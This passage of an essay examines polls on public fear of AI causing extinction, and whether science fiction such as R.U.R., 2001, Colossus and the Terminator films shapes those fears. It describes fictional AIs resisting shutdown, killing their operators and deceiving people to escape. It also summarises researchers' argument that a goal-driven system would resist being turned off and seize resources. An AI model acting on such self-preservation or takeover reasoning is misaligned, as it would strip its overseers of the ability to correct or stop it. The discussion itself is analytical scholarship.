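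As with Hawking's 2014 warning, it matters whether a question is about what AI "could" do or what it will do. Only 10% of YouGov's respondents said AI could not possibly end the human race, but fewer than half thought it at least somewhat likely to. This distinction may partly explain why 44% were worried when Monmouth asked in 2015 about a threat that AI "could eventually" pose, while only 27% had told YouGov a few months earlier that AI probably would end humanity.

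The effect of time limits is clearer because Rethink Priorities tested two of them on the same people. Extending the deadline from 10 years to 50 raised the share who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely from 9% to 22%. YouGov found the same pattern for extinction from any cause, which 18% thought at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium. Monmouth asked about "eventually" and the British Science Association about "long-term survival", so neither set a deadline. Zhang and Dafoe set a ten-year limit when they asked people to rate global dangers in 2018. They suggested that the public expected the worst harm from AI to come later than that, which these results make more plausible.

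The last large difference between the polls is whether respondents could choose more than one danger. YouGov's respondents rated nine possible causes of extinction separately, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. They could be concerned about as many causes as they liked, and one in ten were concerned about all nine. Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. Someone who thought AI almost as dangerous as nuclear war would not have counted towards the 4%, so it may understate concern as badly as YouGov's 46% overstates it.

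In YouGov's ratings, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% compared with 30%), but the gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasion. Young Americans seem readier to express concern about many possible causes of extinction, which may be why so many of them agreed with Hawking in 2014.

Question order mattered less than one might expect. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults asked about AI and extinction just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this might have alarmed people, so YouGov moved the "profound risks" question later in its second poll and also let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% were concerned. Monmouth's questions about armed drones may therefore have raised worry less in 2015 than one would suspect, though YouGov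 did not test that case.

How a pollster describes AI may matter more. In early 2023 Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, but Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48% in April. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thinks may have made people imagine something hostile. The two polls also differed in their samples and answer options, so the description can't explain all of the 39-point gap.

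### Worry from day to day

As Rethink Priorities notes, people answering YouGov's question about concern might be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the thought makes them. Someone can say they are very concerned about extinction because it would be terrible, yet rarely think about it.

Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. Less than 10% worried a lot or more, even though the question covered every kind of harm, including job losses. Worry was also more closely linked to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. The share who often worried about extinction in particular was probably even smaller.

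These figures would be easier to interpret if Rethink Priorities had asked the same question about other dangers, because daily worry about nuclear war might well be low too.

People may also have understated their fears. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people who hide an embarrassing opinion will still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said so themselves. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether some respondents were holding back or people were just bad at guessing what others think. Even if 18% were the true figure, it would be far below the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned.

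### Where the answers come from

These figures may be so changeable because many respondents have no opinion and make one up. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined a study that had asked the same Americans the same political questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

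Converse also found that people's answers from four years earlier predicted their latest answers as well as those from two years earlier did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answers should have predicted less well. He concluded that the public was split into people with firm opinions, who hardly ever changed them, and people with no opinion, who answered as if tossing a coin. Political scientists call these random answers non-attitudes. The model fitted a question about government and private enterprise almost perfectly. It fitted other questions less well, apparently because a few people really were changing their minds.

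If a share *s* of people have firm opinions and everyone else answers at random each time, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. For this to equal 13 in 20, *s* must be 0.3, so seven people in ten are guessing. If the same share guessed on a yes-or-no question about whether AI threatens human survival, and everyone with a firm opinion saw no threat, the poll would still report that 35% saw one, close to the 36% that the British Science Association reported in 2016.

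That is an extreme case, but Monmouth's 2015 results make it hard to dismiss. If people chose at random among Monmouth's four answers, 50% would be counted as worried, including 25% as very worried. Among respondents with a high school education or less, the figures were 54% and 22%. Among college graduates they were 28% and 7%, which random answers could not produce. Converse would expect this pattern if less educated people were more likely to guess. But the pattern would be the same if half of the less educated respondents really were worried, and no one can tell which is true from a single interview.

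Ruth, the invented bookkeeper who has seen two of the Terminator films, has never thought about AI policy. Today she says she is somewhat worried about AI. If Converse is right about people like her, she can picture a killer robot but has no opinion on whether real AI endangers anyone, and in two years she might just as easily say she is not worried. The films would then have little to do with her answer.

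John Zaller, another political scientist, thinks people like Ruth have too many thoughts on a subject to give a consistent answer. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) looks back on the theory he published in 1992. He argues that most people have considerations both for and against something, and answer from whichever come to mind most easily. A man who likes public services but hates taxes may want to cut services if a pollster calls when his taxes are due. A few months later, after a news report about teachers losing their jobs, he may want the opposite.

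Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, had tested an early version of this idea by asking people what came to mind when they heard a question. They interviewed 457 Americans by telephone about government services, living standards and aid to Black Americans, and 360 of them again about a month later. Those who had to stop and think before answering made about four relevant comments per issue, and even the least informed usually made one or two. Over the two interviews, about two-thirds of respondents gave reasons on both sides. This is evidence against the idea that most of them had no thoughts on these issues. But people had been hearing about taxes and welfare all their lives, while many Americans in 2015 had not even heard of AI.

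On Zaller's account, The Terminator matters a great deal to Ruth's answer because she has few other thoughts about AI, and a question about the end of the human race is almost certain to remind her of it. A question about hospitals might remind her of software that finds tumours, and she would then sound optimistic. If a pollster asked whether the government should license AI developers, the films would be of little use to her.

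In one poll in 2023, 70% of Dupont's British respondents said that AI at least as intelligent as a human would be dangerous. Several of them gave the Terminator films as a reason, and one said only "I've seen Terminator". People who rated the danger low often had no better reasons. Most commonly, they said that they weren't sure or that it was a gut reaction. All these explanations may be afterthoughts, but the mentions of Terminator suggest that a film was among the first things some people thought of.

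A more charitable explanation is that people have stable opinions and pollsters ask vague questions. Christopher Achen argued this in 1975, after finding that well-informed people's answers changed almost as much as everyone else's. Zaller reports that later researchers with better data found both vague questions and weak opinions. He also accepts that attitudes look much more stable when researchers average answers to many questions. Most of the early polls about AI asked only one or two questions about human survival, too few to average out the vagueness.

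Questions about probability may be especially hard for people who have not thought about the subject. In the online discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a Forecasting Research Institute employee wrote that the staff were surprised by how much the public's estimates depended on whether people gave probabilities or odds. The employee thought experts were probably less affected because most had already formed a view.

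### Fears that people seldom think about

A latent concern can still be strong when something brings it to mind. Someone who is afraid of snakes may go months without thinking of one, and still refuse to walk through long grass after a neighbour reports seeing an adder. If Ruth's unease about thinking machines is like this, the low figures for daily worry and unprompted mentions are weak evidence of how she will react when Hinton appears on the news.

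Converse's own evidence gives this reply some support. He found that people's loyalty to a political party was far more stable than their opinions on policy, and he expected the same of their feelings about familiar groups. Someone could therefore have a lasting dislike of intelligent machines without a settled opinion on AI policy. But people may not have felt about machines as they did about parties, since few of them had dealt with an intelligent machine before 2022.

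Zaller came to think his 1992 book had neglected attitudes of this kind. He borrows the term "latent opinion" from the political scientist V. O. Key, who used it for opinions that polls may miss but that are likely to emerge later. In 1963 President Kennedy believed voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show such a deep commitment, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. He also names fear of communism as an attitude that political leaders could not easily change.

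Latent fear would affect how people receive a warning. In Zaller's model, people accept or reject a message partly according to what they already feel, and what they accept becomes one more consideration the next time somebody asks their opinion. Ruth might believe Hinton at once because he seems to confirm something she has long suspected. A colleague who has always thought of computers as glorified calculators might hear the same interview and not worry.

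Rethink Priorities found a little evidence that the answers reflect real opinions. People who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, which would not happen if they were answering at random. But people with a general dislike of AI could answer the same way without any particular fear of extinction.

If people respond strongly to a warning, one can always say afterwards that they had a latent fear all along. The early polls did not test such a claim. To do so, a pollster would have had to question people before 2022 and question the same people again after the warnings of 2023, to see whether those who had said they were worried responded most strongly.

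Zaller's theory fits the AI polls best. It explains why the figures change so much with the question and why some people justify their answers with a film, without assuming that most respondents were guessing. If it is right, the early polls show that many people already had alarming thoughts about AI that a question could bring to mind. That counts against the view that the public first met the idea in 2023, or had thought it too absurd to consider.

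Monmouth counted 44% of respondents as worried in 2015, but the 16% who were very worried are a better guide to how many were afraid, and even they may not have thought about it often. In April 2023, after months of headlines about ChatGPT, fewer than 10% of Americans worried a lot about AI's effects of any kind.

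## What did science fiction teach people to expect of AI?

If Ruth answers a pollster with whatever comes to mind first, the films she has seen can affect her answer. The two Terminator films she has seen belong to a tradition older than the electronic computer. Stories in that tradition give different reasons why a machine would turn on its makers, and some come much closer than The Terminator to what worried AI researchers have in mind.

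### From R.U.R. to Ex Machina

In Mary Shelley's Frankenstein (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to build a mate for his creature because their descendants might endanger the human species. The Czech writer Karel Čapek took up that fear in his play R.U.R. (1920), in which a factory sells artificial workers called robots, from *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour. Within a decade the world economy depends on them. The robots then revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. By 1923, about a century before ChatGPT, the play was available in thirty languages, and the New York production ran for 184 performances.

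The robots in Čapek's play have a grievance. *Enslaved Minds*, an essay that draws on the play, compares them to human slaves and suggests that intelligent machines might likewise be justified in rebelling. Čapek thought the play was partly a comedy, with a hopeful ending in which two robots fall in love, and he was disappointed that critics found it so pessimistic.

In Stanley Kubrick's 2001: A Space Odyssey (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. It has no humanoid body and no grievance against human beings in general. When HAL begins to behave erratically, two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL decides that this would endanger the mission, so it kills most of the crew before the last astronaut shuts it down.

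In Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons to prevent war. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, and the two machines take over the world and end war by threatening to kill anyone who disobeys. Colossus does what its makers asked for, but in a way they would never have agreed to. They secretly try to regain control, but fail.

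In WarGames (1983), the US military hands launch decisions to a computer because some missile officers refused to launch during a drill. A teenage hacker then starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer prepares for a real nuclear war. The danger comes from a mistake, and it ends when the computer learns that neither side can win. The film took $124.6 million at the box office.

The Terminator came out the following year and earned only $78 million at the box office. In the film's 2029, a defence computer called Skynet has started a nuclear war and is hunting down the survivors. The survivors are winning, so Skynet sends a killer robot that looks like a man back to 1984 to murder their leader's mother before he is born. Terminator 2 (1991) earned about $520 million. It added much of what people now remember about Skynet, including the moment it becomes self-aware and its operators'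 panicked attempt to turn it off. It also introduced Miles Dyson, a likeable engineer who is horrified to learn what his invention will lead to.

Four more Terminator films had come out by 2019. The one released in 2015, a few months after Monmouth's first poll, grossed $441 million. Box-office figures understate how many people have seen these films because they leave out television and home video, and they don't measure what viewers believed afterwards.

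In The Matrix (1999), the machines have already won a war against humans. They keep people in a simulated world, and most of the prisoners never find out. In Ex Machina (2014), which has no war, a robot called Ava persuades a young programmer that she cares about him so that he will help her escape from the house where her inventor keeps her. She and another robot kill the inventor, and she leaves the programmer locked inside.

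### Four hopes and the fears attached to them

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then no longer need one another. The last pair is dominance and uprising: the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, and the fear that it will turn against them.

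Colossus and Skynet clearly illustrate the last pair, since governments wanted both machines for defence. According to Cave and Dihal, control links the hope and the fear in each pair. A powerful weapon that reassures its owner becomes terrifying if the owner loses control of it. Dihal has argued in a lecture that the hopes and fears are hard to separate because a machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil people's hopes, and those same qualities would let it refuse. For example, a mechanical servant that can work out what its master wants without instructions can probably also decide that it would prefer to do something else.

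An analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, describes the analysis.

How often machines rebel in films does not show how likely real machines are to rebel. Avin points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that fictional accounts of AI have to entertain an audience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the resulting distortion "good story bias". A film in which engineers notice a fault and correct it would be dull, even if that is what usually happens.

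The rebel machine is also less prominent in some countries' stories than in English-language ones. According to the Royal Society, Japan's best-known intelligent machine is Doraemon, a podgy, friendly blue robot cat, and Japanese stories more often present AI as a friend or a tool. Almost all the early polls about AI and human survival came from the United States or Britain, where the Terminator was more familiar than Doraemon.

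### What the British public had heard

Frightening stories can prime a culture to fear AI only if people have absorbed them. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) tested this by turning the eight hopes and fears into short statements and showing them to members of the British public. The market research company GfK, working for the BBC, invited all the members of an online panel of more than 20,000 people, and 1,078 completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population.

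The survey ended early for the 15% who had not heard of AI or weren't sure, so the figures in the table evidently describe the other 85%. These respondents saw a definition of AI and then the eight statements in random order. They said which ones they had come across in the media or in conversation, and rated each on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited. Cave and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. They measured likelihood the same way.

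| Hope or fear | What the statement said AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease (hope) | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising (fear) | "Enable computers to become more powerful than us" | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
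| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen "our military power" with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation (fear) | Make people prefer AI's company to that of humans | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality (hope) | Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

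Uprising was the third best known of the eight ideas, and more than six times as many people were concerned about it as were excited. In each age group, between 20% and 23% expected it to affect them in their lifetimes. Only 30% of respondents gave it a high score for likelihood and 16% gave it a low one, while the rest chose something in between or gave no answer. Cave and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they list uprising among four ideas that most respondents thought likely to come true.

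The statement about uprising also doesn't mention anyone dying, or even a revolt. A respondent could be concerned about computers becoming "more powerful than us" because they expect a few companies to own the computers, or expect people to depend on software they don't understand. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Britons feared extinction.

Only 44% had heard the idea, which is surprising given how famous the Terminator films are. Such a bland sentence may not have reminded people of Skynet, or they may not have counted films as "in the media". Those who had heard the idea may have got it from the news.

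Only 13% of respondents had heard the idea that people might become more machine than human, but 38% were concerned about it, so at least 25% were concerned about something they said they had never heard of. We may therefore not need decades of films to explain why many people give a worried answer when a pollster describes an unpleasant future.

Comparisons between groups also hint that the people who hear the uprising story most may not be the ones who fear AI most. In Britain, 47% of people in the higher social grades had heard of the uprising idea, compared with 39% in the lower grades, who have less education and income on average. Among men, 48% had heard of it, compared with 39% of women. Yet in Monmouth's 2015 American poll, less educated people were much more worried about human survival than graduates were, and women were more often very worried than men. The two surveys differ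 in country and wording, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Before showing the statements, Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of them named The Terminator. Six named A.I. Artificial Intelligence, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him, probably because its title matches the question. People asked to define AI have little reason to cite a film, so the low number doesn't show that films didn't influence them. Cave and colleagues considered the sample too small to draw a conclusion either way.

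### Skynet and the researchers' argument

Bostrom and many other researchers begin their argument with a system that plans better than people do and has a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. Whatever the goal is, the system is less likely to achieve it if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire money, computers or anything else that would help. If it is capable enough, it succeeds, and people lose control of their future or die because they were in the way. Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants on a site that engineers, who don't hate ants, are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

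Terminator 2 has several of these elements. Skynet attacks when its operators try to turn it off, which does not happen in the 1984 film, where it decides that all people are a threat. In both films the machine acts on its own, unlike a weapon misused by a dictator, and the military has trusted a computer with decisions that people used to make. This last element is close to real policy, and Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes two researchers, Watts and Bode, who find references to Terminator everywhere in discussions of autonomous weapons.

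The researchers' worry resembles science fiction partly because some of it came from fiction. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control eventually, and he cited Samuel Butler's novel Erewhon (1872), whose characters ban machinery for fear of what it might become. Whether the argument about goals and shutdown is sound doesn't depend on where the worry came from, so a sceptic who called it an old story in technical language would not have shown that the argument is wrong.

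The most important difference is the motive. Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, but the researchers' argument doesn't involve consciousness. A chess program tries to protect its queen without feeling anything, and a more capable system could protect its own power supply in the same way. The films mostly explain Skynet's attack as self-defence, which is closer to what the researchers describe than the hatred of humanity people often remember. HAL and Colossus are closer still because each is trying to carry out its assignment.

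Fictional AIs have humanoid bodies for reasons that have more to do with film-making than with AI. The Royal Society notes that cinema needs bodies on screen, and that human actors make machines easy to identify with. Wright (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, summarises a study by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues, who found that humanlike machines were the most common of four types of AI in the genre. Butterick, in *Domination*, thinks Skynet's robot soldiers make no economic sense, since an intelligent machine would have simpler and cheaper ways to fight. He finds HAL the most believable AI in fiction, because it has to rely on persuasion and the ship's own systems. Researchers who discuss how an AI might kill large numbers of people mention engineered diseases more often than robot soldiers.

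The timing in the films is also odd. In Terminator 2, Skynet starts a nuclear war less than a month after being switched on, then spends decades failing to finish off the survivors. Some scholars expect a real takeover attempt to succeed or fail quickly. Others worry about a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another and find they can't take them back. Neither group expects a sudden attack followed by a long war.

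That long war gives the heroes time to win, and in the first film they are about to do so when Skynet sends its assassin into the past. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' premise, because a machine that plans far better than its opponents should not lose to them. Many of the researchers are afraid precisely because there might be no second attempt. The endings of R.U.R. and Colossus are closer to the one they describe.

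Because of these differences, someone can dismiss the film and still take the danger seriously. Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, has complained that the picture in the Terminator films is "not coherent with the current understanding of how AI systems are built". Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom Curtin quotes, called many of the details in such films "completely ludicrous". He accepted that AI might cause a lot of harm, but not in the way the films show.

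### What Ruth would make of the warning

Suppose Ruth hears on the radio in May 2023 that experts want to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Nobody has to explain to her that a machine might act against its makers, that they might be unable to turn it off, or that everyone could be at risk. The experts' statement doesn't describe how extinction would happen, so she can imagine something like Skynet.

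She would then get several things wrong. She might expect the danger to begin when a machine becomes conscious, and conclude that ChatGPT is harmless because it isn't conscious. She might look for the danger in robots and missile bases, although the pause letter was addressed to laboratories whose best-known products wrote text. And she might assume that people would recognise the enemy and have years to fight back.

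The Royal Society worried that such false fears would distract people from problems AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. But if the researchers are right, the Terminator films could also make Ruth too relaxed, because she would be waiting for signs that might never come. Colossus would have prepared her better, because its machine has no humanoid army and doesn't hate people. Its makers realise what they have asked for only after they have given it control of the missiles.

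## Does watching science fiction make people more afraid of AI?

Americans who watch a lot of science fiction are at most slightly more afraid of AI than those who watch little, and on some measures they view it more favorably. But comparing heavy and light viewers is a poor way to judge how stories of killer robots affected the country as a whole, because even people who never watch such films usually know the plot.

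### How a film could change a belief

The best-known explanation is cultivation, the theory that long exposure to recurring media portrayals changes what people believe about the world. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, developed it in the 1970s after counting violent acts in television drama, where violence was far more common than in real life. He argued that watching such programmes for years would make people think the real world was more dangerous. Heavy viewers are slightly more likely to think this. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan found an average correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and belief, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

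Cultivation depends on repetition, so it should make people afraid of AI only if most of the AI they see on screen is frightening, which is uncertain. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 and asked which images of AI came to mind. The most popular answer was helpful robots, chosen by 647 people, while 527 chose killer robots. Even the Terminator films left a mixed impression. About 35% thought they portrayed AI negatively, 16% positively and 40% both, perhaps because the second film has a Terminator that protects the hero.

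Another explanation is absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping centre. The students who became most absorbed were the most likely to agree afterwards with beliefs the story implied, for example that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. They also noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. Some of those students may have been absorbed because they already agreed, but the result suggests that people absorbed in a story don't question it much.

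A film can also supply a vivid example, and people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* applies this idea to microchips that people wear under the skin. Few people would say their beliefs about such chips come from fiction. But each film that shows someone using a chip to track its wearer makes that image easier to recall, and people use it to fill in what they don't know about real chips.

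In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a related mistake that he called generalising from fictional evidence. A person who brings up The Matrix in a discussion of AI is treating it as something that happened, when its writers invented it to make a good film. Yudkowsky doubted that it helps to say first that real AI won't be exactly like The Matrix, because someone who starts from the film will probably not move far enough away from it. The mistake can also make people less afraid, since a viewer who remembers the heroes winning may generalise from that.

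These explanations predict different survey results. If cultivation is right, fear should rise a little with each year of viewing. If one vivid example is enough, most of the effect should come from the first film, or from a friend's description of it, and a fan who has seen fifty such films should be hardly more afraid than Ruth, who has seen two.

### What surveys of viewers found

The main evidence that science fiction viewers are more afraid of AI comes from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, which 1,541 adults completed in May 2015. Respondents rated how afraid they were of 88 things on a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). Four of the items were about AI or robots, including "robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". People rated all four so similarly that researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

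The average score was 1.93, just below "slightly afraid". The researchers classed 26% of respondents as afraid or very afraid, but that figure depends on the cutoff. Another analysis of the same survey classed more than a third of respondents as "technophobes", according to the press release *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (Baylor University, 2017).

People who watched more science fiction had higher fear scores, even after the researchers allowed for sex, age, education, income and employment. But the correlation was only 0.06, and viewing explained an extra 0.4% of the variation in fear. With a correlation of that size, about 52% of the heavier-viewing half of respondents would be in the more fearful half, compared with 48% of the lighter-viewing half. Education was more strongly related to fear, with more educated people tending to be less afraid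 (a correlation of −0.13).

Even this small result is hard to interpret because the question about viewing covered science fiction, fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies. Someone who watched only vampire series would have counted as a heavy viewer. Two of the four items in the fear score were about robots replacing workers and people trusting AI to do work, and none mentioned human extinction. Fear of AI also correlated with fear of drones (0.36), loneliness (0.25) and unemployment (0.23), so part of the score probably measures how fearful a person is in general. If fearful people watch slightly more of these genres, that alone could produce a correlation of 0.06.

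Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) based its headline on the same survey, in which death ranked 43rd, below robots replacing the workforce. Christopher Bader, one of the survey's authors, said in the article that answers about fear mix how horrible a thing would be with how likely it seems. Rethink Priorities later said much the same about answers on concern. A film could easily affect one of these judgments without affecting the other.

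A second survey appears to contradict the first. In March 2020, Paul Brewer and his colleagues at the University of Delaware asked a representative sample of Americans about AI and their viewing habits. According to the university's announcement, *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views of AI technology* (2020), 67% of frequent science fiction viewers favoured developing AI, compared with 55% of non-viewers. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. Brewer found this interesting because films often portray AI negatively.

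Most of that gap seems to have come from who the viewers were. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found that science fiction viewing no longer significantly predicted support for AI after they controlled for factors including sex, education, income, politics, deference to scientists and interest in technology news. These controls may hide some of science fiction's effect, since watching it could get some people interested in technology news.

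Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their 1,936 respondents again about six months later, so unlike the Chapman researchers, they could test whether frequent viewers' opinions changed differently from other people's. Again they found no significant relationship. On a scale of support from 0 to 4, someone who watched science fiction nearly every day ended up an estimated 0.06 points more favourable than an otherwise similar person who hardly watched it. Given the margin of error, a difference of more than about 0.12 points in the other direction would be hard to reconcile with their data. However, six months is a short time, and most viewers had been watching for years before the first interview.

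Brewer and colleagues did find that viewing mattered in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more than half a point more favourable to AI than people who did not watch it. Among fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family were almost a point less favourable than those who never did. The researchers suggest that mostly cheerful news made the frightening films seem exaggerated, while conversations dwelt on those films. Both explanations are plausible, but people who follow technology news probably also talk about it, so the two effects would partly cancel for many fans. Together with a third combination, these effects raised the share of variation that the analysis explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

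Before ChatGPT existed, Brewer and colleagues asked people in an open survey question what first came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. About 13% mentioned some danger or described AI as frightening, and 9% mentioned progress. News stories of the period leaned the other way, with 55% presenting AI as progress and 33% as a danger. Frequent science fiction viewers were no more likely than others to mention a danger, so these answers don't suggest that films explain the public's gloomier view.

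They were more likely to mention science fiction, as one would expect. 203 people named a fictional AI or something similar, including 35 who named The Terminator or Skynet, and 56 people mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. People who mentioned any kind of danger supported AI less than other respondents did, but people whose first thought about AI came from science fiction were apparently about as willing as anyone else to see it developed.

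Nader and colleagues came closest to asking about catastrophe. Given a list of things AI might be able to do, 228 of their respondents, or 19%, ticked "take over the world". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than people who did not.

Believing that films are realistic seemed to make more difference. Of the people who thought entertainment media portrayed AI realistically, 24% believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report this difference as significant, but with groups of that size it could easily be chance. Their test probably also included people with no view on realism, who seem to have chosen that answer less often than either group. Belief in realism was more clearly linked to optimism. About 66% of people who found the portrayals realistic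 were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 44% of those who did not, so they may not have had killer robots in mind when they called the portrayals realistic.

### Experiments on "killer robots" and other cues

Unlike a survey of viewers, an experiment can separate the effects of films from differences in who chooses to watch them, because the researcher decides at random who sees what. Writing in Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe an experiment about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

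Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a series of hit films and television programmes they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, as an experimental prime, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more opposed to them.

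Neither the film questions nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The phrase had also made no difference in an earlier survey, which Carpenter described on the blog Duck of Minerva. She concluded that people disliked the weapons themselves and that campaigners were voicing a concern the public already had.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction, however, were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other respondents, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter found this effect of question order only among the most devoted fans, a small part of the sample, so another experiment would need to repeat it before one could rely on it much. The comparison between fans and other people isn't experimental, since nobody assigned them to watch the films. Fans may have thought more about armed robots because the subject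 interests them.

Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Only a few cited science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. In Dupont's British polls of 2023, by contrast, several people cited the Terminator films when explaining why intelligent AI would be dangerous. The different questions may explain this. Armies already kill people, so people can object to machines doing it without imagining anything new, but they have to imagine a lot to say what a superhuman machine would do.

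Pictures may affect people more than a list of film titles, which is a weak cue. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and others in which participants saw images of either menacing AI, such as Skynet, or gentle helper robots, and read a passage that presented AI as progress or as a danger. Support for AI was lowest among those given the menacing images and the danger passage, and highest among those given the gentle images and the progress passage. The films' images may strengthen a warning someone is already making. The experiment measured opinions right after people saw the images, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

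In another experiment, some participants watched a whole film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanoid robots were. People with a clearer idea also felt more of a connection to such robots, which would be surprising if robot films mainly taught people to be afraid. A film about a murderous robot, or about an AI without a humanoid body, might have had a different effect.

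### Why the results conflict

The four main studies differ in what they counted as exposure to fiction and in what they asked about AI.

| Study | Exposure to fiction | Attitude to AI | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman survey, 2015 | How often people watched science fiction, fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies | Fear of robots and AI, including effects on work | Slightly more fear among heavier viewers |
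| Young and Carpenter | How many of a list of films and programmes people had seen | Opposition to autonomous weapons | More opposition among the most devoted fans |
| Brewer and colleagues | How often people watched science fiction | Support for developing and funding AI, and opposition to a ban | More support in the raw figures, no significant relationship once they allowed for other differences |
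| Nader and colleagues | Whether people got information about AI from entertainment | Belief that AI could take over the world | None |

The same person could fit all four results. A Star Trek fan might want the government to fund AI research, object to robots that choose whom to shoot, feel slightly afraid of where AI is heading, and still not expect it to take over the world. People can both support a technology and fear it, and those who expect AI to be powerful have reasons to do both.

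A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 asked about two technologies that exist mostly in fiction, copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable. People who felt more immersed in the science fiction they watched were more likely to believe that both would one day exist. Frequent viewers were also more supportive of copying minds, even though some television shows have portrayed it as very unpleasant. If fiction has the same effect on views of AI, it may persuade people that powerful machines are coming but leave them to decide whether that is good.

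A more serious problem is that science fiction fans already differ from other people. Science fiction attracts people who like technology, which would make viewers look favourable to AI even if the films made them more wary. It may also attract people who enjoy imagining disasters, who would look more afraid even if the films had no effect. Researchers can adjust for age, education and other things they have measured, but they don't usually measure how much people enjoy stories about the end of the world.

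Researchers also have to rely on what people remember and choose to report about their viewing. "Science fiction" is a broad category that includes both WALL-E and The Terminator. Someone who watched a great deal of it twenty years ago but hardly watches it now would have counted as a non-viewer in Brewer and colleagues' study. Errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true correlation in the Chapman survey could be larger than 0.06, but it would have to be several times larger for viewing to predict well who is afraid.

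### The missing control group

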